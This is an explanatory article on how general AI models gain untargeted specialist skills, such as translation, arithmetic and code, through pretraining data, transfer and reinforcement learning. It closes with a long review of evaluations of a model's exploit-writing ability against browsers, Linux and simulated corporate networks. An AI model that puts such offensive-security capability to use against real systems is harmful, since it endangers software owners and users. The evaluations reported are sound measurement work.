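# Specialist skills that AI models acquire without being trained for them

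## What counts as a skill a model was not trained for?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models, which they train for a wide range of tasks rather than one field. Some of these models now perform specialist tasks near or above the level of people who work in the field. They write software exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), answer expert questions in chemistry and virology, and change people's political views in conversation. The developers often say they never trained the model for the skill.

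The claim that a model was not trained for a skill can mean several things, and the differences matter for predicting what the next model will be able to do. A skill that came from a large number of chemistry papers in the training data is easier to explain and foresee than one with no visible source.

### How developers train and test a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It receives text and predicts the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, and the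 rest was a second, more selective web collection, books and Wikipedia.

People choose this text, but only loosely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), teams filter out harmful content, delete duplicates, balance topics and sometimes remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. They also weight their sources. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of their filtered web text. That choice favours encyclopaedic writing in general, which includes some chemistry, although nobody was aiming at chemistry.

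All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of examples of a particular task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, with the answers attached. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. In "few-shot" prompting, by contrast, the user puts some worked examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model's parameters do not change.

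A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 short programming problems. The OpenAI team wrote them by hand because their training data came from GitHub, a public code-sharing site already full of solutions to existing problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a plain-English note on what the function should do. Software then runs the model's answer against an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

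The score depends on how many tries the model gets. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and estimated the chance that k random picks would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all problems,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With k = 1 this is just the share of programs that work. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try and 70.2% with a hundred. A score is therefore partly a measure of effort, and researchers call that effort elicitation: everything someone does, through prompts, tools, extra tries or fine-tuning, to draw out what a model can do.

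### Three meanings of "never trained for it"

On the strictest definition, a model was not trained for a skill only if its training data contained no text from that field. Almost no modern model can be used to test this, because almost all train on the web. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford came close to such a test in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained models on English text from before 1931, which predates digital computers, and gave them HumanEval programming problems with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. With a hundred tries per problem, the models solved some. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small edit to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

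Models of the same design trained on the web did far better. So a skill can appear without text from its field, but in this experiment the skill was very small. The date filter also let some later text through, from which the largest model, talkie (13 billion parameters), picked up details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

On a weaker reading, a model was not trained for a skill if its training data contained examples of the skill but nobody selected them to teach it. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, translated well although its makers had not deliberately included translation examples. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found that 0.34% of the passages in PaLM's training data contained at least one sentence together with its translation. These passages yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs across at least 44 languages.

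They then trained small versions of PaLM with and without those pairs. At 1 billion parameters, for languages with plenty of text, removing the pairs lowered scores on translation into English by 7.4 BLEU points when the prompt held no examples. (BLEU measures how closely the wording of a machine translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.) At 8 billion, the loss was about 2 to 3 points. The accidental text therefore contributed a good deal to the models' ability to translate, though less in the bigger model, and nobody repeated the experiment at full size. The search also led to better prompts. Translations in the training data often followed a label in their own language, such as "Français:" rather than "French:". Prompts in that style raised PaLM's scores for translation out of English by an average of 14 points on chrF, a related scale.

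The remaining possibility is that the model was trained in a closely related field. A company that trains a model on programming tasks has not, strictly speaking, trained it to write exploits, but breaking a program requires following it as closely as repairing it does. Researchers use the term "transfer" for improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another, and exploit writing by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an obvious candidate. In such cases, a company can truthfully say it never trained for a skill and still leave out the most useful fact, which is that it trained for a related one.

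In all these situations the skill is untargeted, meaning that the developer chose no part of training to produce it. How to forecast the skill depends on its source. If it comes from text that was in the training data by accident, inspecting the data gives some warning. A skill that comes from training on a related skill will probably improve whenever the related skill does. Programming is one such related skill, and developers work hard to improve it.

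### Two old cases: GPT-2's French, GPT-3's sums and programs

OpenAI's early models are still worth reviewing, even though their scores are trivial by present standards, because OpenAI published far more about their training data than is usual today.

Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They deliberately removed pages that were not in English, but still tested the model on translation by putting a few pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt. It scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than replacing words one at a time using a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 from French to English, better than several of the systems other researchers had built to learn translation without paired texts, though the best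 of those systems scored 33.5.

The result surprised the team, so they ran a language detector over the data. It found 10 megabytes of French, about one part in 4,000 of the data and roughly 500 times less than such translation systems normally used. The remaining French included phrases that English pages quoted and then explained. One page gave the old patent marking "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" with its English meaning. Discarding foreign-language pages doesn't remove quotations inside English ones. GPT-2's French therefore belongs under unselected text rather than absent text, and it shows that text can remain in the data after a deliberate attempt to remove it.

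A year later Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random instances of each, and counted only exactly correct answers. Nobody had trained it on arithmetic as a task. With examples in the prompt, it got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, but only about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five. To check whether it had memorized the answers, the team searched the training data for the three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. When GPT-3 was wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1, which suggests errors in calculation more than in recall.

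That rules out a simple lookup of those exact sums, at least in the two layouts the team searched for ("a + b =" and "a plus b"), but the skill can still depend on the data. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on language models, cites work in which accuracy on arithmetic closely tracked how often the numbers occurred in text collections. The web contains many worked sums, and GPT-3 seems to have learned the procedure imperfectly from them.

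GPT-3's ability to program had a similar origin. Chen and colleagues noticed that it could write simple Python programs from a plain-English note, although it was "not explicitly trained for code generation". It probably learned this from code that appeared in its training data alongside descriptions of what the code should do. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) repeats this explanation.

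HumanEval scores from the same period rose as code went from an incidental part of the training data to the purpose of training. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters solved none of the problems when given one attempt at each. GPT-J, half that size but with 8% GitHub code in its training data, solved 11.4%. Codex, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python, solved 28.8%, and further fine-tuning on self-contained, correct functions raised that to 37.7%. GPT-J differed from the others in more than its data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on code. The zero may also understate what GPT models could do without fine-tuning on code, because OpenAI's staff had already seen GPT-3 write working programs, and the version they tested had less than a tenth of the full model's parameters.

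### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Placing a skill in one of these categories requires access that usually only the developer has. To show that a field's text was absent, an investigator has to search the whole training set thoroughly. Levine and colleagues missed some text even with a fixed cutoff date and a purpose-built filter. To show that the text was there by accident, the investigator also needs records of how staff chose and weighted their sources. Showing that the text mattered requires a second training run without it. Briakou and colleagues could do this because they worked at Google.

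When a skill is close to one the model was trained for, the useful documents are the list of post-training tasks, the rules the checking programs used to give rewards, and the same model's scores before and after that training, rather than the pretraining text.

Developers often check whether test problems have leaked into the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-copies and the same problem in other words. Finding no matches is good evidence that a model has not memorised the answers, but it doesn't show whether the model was trained in the field that the benchmark covers. In that project the models plainly were, since the aim was to make them better at working in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

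Even a model's developers can lose track of what it was trained on. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Outsiders have much less information about what a model was trained for. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of that drop may reflect new questions and newly added companies. Training data has long been among the subjects on which companies disclose least, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about it. When a developer says that a skill was never a target, an outsider usually cannot find out exactly what that rules out. If the skill is close to programming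 or mathematics, it is safer to assume that the model was trained on a related skill, because programs can check answers in those fields, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on AI often call such skills emergent, which causes confusion because the word has two meanings. One is "unplanned". Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, warned that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) gives two examples from GPT-3. Its ability to learn practical tasks from examples in the prompt was apparently discovered only after training, and its ability to reason step by step was discovered several months after OpenAI had released it widely.

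The other meaning concerns model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Performance stays near chance as models grow, then climbs well above it past some threshold. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or a product of the scoring. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Wei and colleagues remark that many of their examples are unpredictable in a further sense, because nobody explicitly put the tasks into pretraining.

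GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers was emergent in both senses, since it was unplanned and appeared suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues report that accuracy was below 1% in every version under 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The model's ability to translate was also unplanned, but it improved gradually. About 7% of the words in its training data were in languages other than English, a larger share than in GPT-2's, but Brown and colleagues did not train it specifically to translate. Its scores rose smoothly with model size in all six translation directions they tested.

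A skill that developers train for can also appear suddenly as models get bigger. Wei and colleagues list an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to add eight-digit numbers by writing out the intermediate steps, which helped only in models with about 40 million parameters or more. OpenAI also trained Codex specifically to write code, but its HumanEval scores rose smoothly with model size. Whether a skill appears suddenly or gradually is therefore no evidence of whether anyone meant to teach it.

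## How can general training produce specialist skill?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how models acquire specialist skills they weren't trained for, and more than one can be true of the same model. A model may learn a field's facts from published papers, apply a method it learned from another field, combine skills that never appeared together in a single text, or benefit from later training in mathematics and programming. The explanations differ in the fields where they predict the most skill, and some have much better evidence than others.

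### The field is already in the text

General text collections contain a great deal of specialist writing because specialists publish their work. SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, draws on web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, GitHub and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. For *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) made a version without code by removing everything from GitHub and Stack Exchange, which left 503 billion tokens. About a fifth of this general-purpose collection had therefore come from two sources that programmers use heavily.

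Predicting technical text well takes more than grammar. Suppose a bug report describes a crash, quotes fifteen lines of code and continues "the fault is in line". Any model trained on enough English can predict that a number comes next. To make the right number probable, a model has to represent something about how the code runs, which the person who wrote the report knew. The same goes for a patent that gives a compound's structure and then its properties, or a forum answer that opens with a diagnosis. Training strengthens whatever improves these predictions, so a model can learn to debug without anyone deciding to teach it. But memorised phrases and shallow cues also improve predictions, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned what the writer knew.

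In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately" and that post-training mostly makes those capabilities usable. They take GPT-2's limited French as a sign that short passages inside unrelated documents can be enough for a model to acquire a skill. They also tested whether medical skill depends on medical text in the training data, and found that models trained without it scored around chance on medical exam questions.

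Aryabumi and colleagues found a similar dependence for general knowledge when they replaced more and more ordinary text with code. Models scored 3.4% lower on factual questions than a model trained without code when code made up a quarter of their data, 31% lower at three quarters, and 86% lower when they were trained only on code.

This explanation works best for fields with a large open literature, such as medicine, chemistry, biology and law. It works much less well for fields where people learn by watching colleagues, or where companies keep the useful documents private. It also explains knowledge of facts better than the ability to solve a problem whose answer nobody has written down.

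### Methods that carry over

To solve a new problem, a model needs a method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents from which two models had learned theirs. Retraining the models without each document in turn would have been far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result from a single trained model:

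influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) for its prediction error on the document, and f for the log-probability of the answer under study. Each ∇ lists how the quantity after it changes with each parameter, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. The score is high if giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

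The team applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents for each of 80 questions. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half needed simple mathematics: two-step sums, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the team found the intermediate results in other documents, which had little influence.

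The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or a formula for finding a slope, in one case a short JavaScript function. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

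So a model can extract a procedure from many examples and apply it to new numbers. But these were school exercises, which fall well short of specialist skill, and a document that helped with one kind of exercise mostly didn't help with another. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, so more influential ones may lie outside it, although Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results.

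Experiments with code test whether methods learned in one field also help in another. Aryabumi and colleagues trained 64 models, including one on ordinary text only and another on code first and then mostly text, each for 400 billion tokens in total. The second scored 8.8% higher in relative terms on a set of reasoning tests in plain English, so a score of 50 would become about 54. In a separate comparison of mixtures, 25% code gave the best reasoning scores, 3.4% above those with no code, while training only on code lowered them by 18.3%.

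The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the tests used tasks such as completing sentences, which are far removed from professional work. The model that started with code also did worse than the text-only model on factual questions. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) similarly found that more code improved performance on arithmetic and tasks whose output has a formal structure, but could harm performance on purely linguistic tasks and those that depend on facts.

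Code also contains comments and documentation, so some of its benefit might come from ordinary content. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which models first trained on abstract, structured data with no real-world subject matter. This improved their later pretraining on language, code and mathematics, which suggests that some of what transfers is the ability to handle steps and structure.

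Fields with explicit procedures, such as programming, statistics, engineering and the quantitative parts of chemistry, should gain most from training on code. The effect may also be growing, because developers now add code on purpose. Aryabumi and colleagues note that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. Adding code to improve a model's programming may also make it better at statistics.

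### Combining skills

Many specialist tasks require several ordinary skills. Analyzing a dispute over a drug patent, for example, takes some chemistry, law and statistics, and a model's training data may include plenty of each without including that dispute.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal turned this idea into a mathematical argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that each piece of text draws on several skills, picked at random from a long list, and that a model's avoidable prediction errors come from failures to apply them. Experiments had already shown that avoidable error falls by roughly half when both the model and its training data grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal derive from this that a model should, after such an increase, handle combinations of 2k skills about as well as it used to handle combinations of k. For example, a model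 that could manage two skills together would then manage four, although nobody had trained it on sets of four.

Could it have seen all those sets in its training data anyway? With a list of 100 skills, the number of ways to choose four is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225.

A web-sized collection has room for 3.9 million short examples, one for each combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five skills give about 75 million, and asking for each combination on any of 100 topics gives 7.5 billion. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would make only 3 billion passages of 100 tokens each. Newer models train on far more text, but few short passages show five named skills at once, and many of those that do will repeat the same common mixtures. Training text is therefore very unlikely to include an example of every combination.

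Yu, Kaur and colleagues built a test on this reasoning, *Skill-Mix* (2023). It picks a set number of skills at random from a list of about 100, including metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and adds a random topic. The model must display all of the skills in a few sentences about the topic. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while many weaker models struggled with three. The team calculated that GPT-4 was probably producing combinations that were not in its training data.

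That is decent evidence that models can combine skills in new ways. It is weaker evidence of expertise, because the skills were mostly rhetorical and logical, and language models did most of the marking. The theory also takes the list of skills as given. If a task needs knowledge that the model lacks, combining skills won't supply it. And in a long technical job one wrong step can ruin the rest, which doesn't happen in a three-sentence paragraph. The fields that should benefit from combining skills are those that draw on several well-documented neighbouring fields.

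### Does training in mathematics and code spread?

Developers now put much of their post-training effort into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, especially in mathematics and programming. If the gains spread widely to other subjects, a company could improve its model's performance in biology by training it on mathematics. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results on how far the gains spread.

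In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and another by fine-tuning it to imitate solutions that a stronger model had written. The table gives percentage scores.

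| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, but unevenly, with a gain of 15 points in science and under 3 in medicine. Imitation did nearly as well in mathematics and science but reduced performance in programming and following instructions. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models that other teams had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer those gains to other areas, though models trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred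 better.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning disturbs the model less than imitation does. They asked both versions to write a resignation email and counted the tokens whose ranking had shifted from the original model's. They found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. The shifted tokens after imitation included many stray uses of "Wait" and "Hmm", habits carried over from working through mathematics.

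*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 public models trained by reinforcement learning with the versions that training started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it, while a larger model from the same series gained 25 points in its own field and 24 outside it. The results by field are more informative. Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

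A controlled experiment by the same team supported the same conclusion. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, but neither mathematics nor code training helped with the knowledge-heavy tests. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge-heavy questions. In *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning in knowledge-heavy fields improved performance both in those fields and on some general reasoning.

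The starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model fresh from pretraining, which had a lot to gain from learning how to answer questions at all. The jump in planning from 10.7 to 65.4 looks like an example of this, since the imitation-trained version also made the jump. Hu and colleagues selected models that could already follow basic instructions before the reinforcement learning began, and their three copies started from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, so there was less left to gain. The models also differed in size, although Hu and colleagues saw no sign that larger models transfer better.

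Newer work supports the idea that much of the gain comes from abilities the base model already had. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on just 5,000 prompts each. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 71.6% to 79.8%, and its HumanEval programming score from 58.5% to 82.9%. Another copy was trained on ordinary chat requests. This time the reward came from a reward model, a second model that scores whole responses by what people tend to prefer and never sees a correct answer. The chat-trained copy scored almost the same, with 79.2% on MATH500 and 82.3% on HumanEval.

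The model probably already had most of the mathematical ability, and either kind of training drew it out, since chat requests are very unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. Better formatting explains little of the improvement, at least on MATH500, where the original model got only 1.8% of the problems wrong because of badly formatted answers. Science improved less. The GPQA score stayed at 43.4% after mathematics training and rose to 49.0% after chat training, but it dropped to about 42% with smaller reward models, so a difference of that size may be noise.

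If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has, the original model should be able to match the trained one when it gets enough tries. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports such a result on MATH500, where reinforcement learning improved single-try accuracy but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries from 95.2% to 92.2%. The trained model seems to have settled on fewer ways of solving problems. Yin and colleagues found no such drop on harder competition problems, where their trained models stayed ahead of the originals at every number of tries up to 32. It is still unclear whether this kind of training adds new ability or mainly makes existing ability more reliable, and the answer could well differ at the much larger scale of commercial training.

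Researchers agree more on which fields are close to each other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases, using guaranteed minimum accuracies, which are lower than measured scores. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed minimum in every other field, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. SQL was the most isolated of the four even though it seems closely related to programming, which shows that intuition about which skills are close can be wrong.

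On this evidence, reinforcement learning on mathematics helps models with programming and other work that proceeds by exact steps. It helps little in law, finance and medicine unless the base model already has the relevant knowledge but uses it badly.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A program can verify a sum, but no comparable check exists for a legal strategy or a research plan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They focus on whether AI can automate AI research, and argue that most tests of this use tasks where success is easy to verify and progress has been rapid. In their own open-ended test, leading AI agents had to produce research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers outright.

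One round of papers shows that a gap exists, but it would take repeated measurements, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make, to show that it is growing. A widening gap is still plausible, because developers can run reinforcement learning cheaply on tasks that a program can grade.

The small-scale experiments partly fit this picture. Yin and colleagues also measured open-ended conversation with AlpacaEval 2, which records how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. Their base model scored 4.3%. Training that rewarded only checkable answers never raised the score above 35.1%, and an existing model trained on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3%. Training with chat requests and a reward model raised the score to 61.2%. So open-ended performance can improve a great deal when training rewards it. But the judge was a language model, and an answer can be pleasant to read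 and still be wrong, so rewarding answers for being preferred is a poor substitute for checking them when the task is a research paper.

The specialist skills that cause most concern probably benefit from general training to different degrees. Exploit writing should benefit from every mechanism, because the web has many bug reports, the work is procedural, it combines several kinds of programming knowledge, and a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. Chemistry and biology have an enormous literature and many standard calculations, but the final check is usually an experiment, which is slow and expensive. Persuasion has no right answer that a program can verify, but developers routinely train models to give responses that people prefer, and this training may be closer to persuasion than training in mathematics is to medicine.

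## Did exploit writing arise without being trained for?

Claude Mythos Preview's exploit writing is the most prominent case of a specialist skill that a developer says it never trained for. Anthropic announced the general-purpose model in April 2026 and withheld it from general release, largely because it could write working attacks on browsers and operating systems. Tests by Anthropic, university groups and the British government leave little doubt that the skill is real. Its origin is harder to establish because almost all public information about the model's training comes from Anthropic.

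### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, for example by reading its source code. Exploit development means using a known weakness to make the software do something its owner forbids, such as run an attacker's code. An attacker needs both, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains, and a model can be much better at one than at the other. (Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress.)

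Software can check either skill. Diagnostic tools show whether an input has corrupted a program's memory, and a test machine can hold a secret file that only a working exploit could read.

### From 2024 to early 2026

Researchers ran the first security tests of AI agents in 2024. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The tests used exercises from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench, a benchmark from that year, included 40 exercises from four competitions. The best models of the time could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023.

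Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, solved 35.9% of the Cybench exercises when it had ten tries at each, and that Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that by April 2026 the model had solved all 35 exercises the company ran, on all ten tries at each. Cybench was by then saturated, meaning the best models scored too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

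Some early progress came without specialist training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models with no security fine-tuning could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers if they had a new toolkit.

AI models became good at finding security flaws before they became good at writing exploits. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software with little prompting. But the same model almost always failed when Anthropic asked it to write exploits on its own.

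### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had fixed them in a newer version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The system card gives the size of this test as 250 attempts, so Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in about 72% of them.

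Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, which Mythos Preview picked out even when the prompt pointed it to a different crash. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test left out the browser's process sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview was far more reliable than the older models at one stage of an attack, on a target with weakened defences.

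A second test covered discovery and exploitation together. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one run from each of about 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst failure on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers, one at tier 3, and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

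Two benchmarks from university researchers appeared the next month. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic's models. One of them, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched bugs in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the vulnerable program and the patch, and software scores it on 16 abilities, the highest of which is running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model reached it with the same setup, though one did on two bugs using its own proprietary tools.

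ExploitGym, led from the University of California, Berkeley, is broader. It has 898 patched flaws, some in the core of the Linux operating system. In the main comparison, models had two hours per flaw, with certain defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if successes through a different flaw are counted. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of those that do. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts.

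These flaws were all public, so a model might have read about them during training. Carlini and colleagues saw this in a few cases, where Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs of old Linux bugs. They put more weight on flaws nobody had reported before, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem in another way with SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). They used 12 real attacks that became public after the training data of every tested model ended. Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 in simulation, with eight tries at each, and took $35 million in pretend money, $15 million more than the next model.

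Remembered answers therefore can't explain the skill, although published security writing probably helped a great deal. Carlini and colleagues say the techniques are well understood and only the bugs and the combinations are new.

The AI Security Institute tested whole attacks in simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to overrun, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones. The institute later tested the version that Anthropic had given its partners in April, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10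 attempts. No other model had finished it.

Neither range has defenders who would notice an intruder, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly protected networks once it has access to them, but that its performance against well-defended ones is unknown. The institute also expects a larger computing budget would have raised the scores.

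| Test | What counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw from a short description | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploits | 2 in several hundred | 181 in 250 |
| ExploitGym | Working exploits, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Bugs with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

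### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. The method comes from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's general capability. On the cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of the same generation, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview was probably a larger step than usual, but the interval is wide enough that the step may have been modest.

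The evidence on vulnerability discovery is less clear, partly because Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that measures it alone. Records from 21 large organisations show 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. By then, Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits to secure their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them.

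The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI still thinks the model may have helped in practice by raising fewer false alarms overall and ranking flaws more accurately, because people spend a lot of time checking reports.

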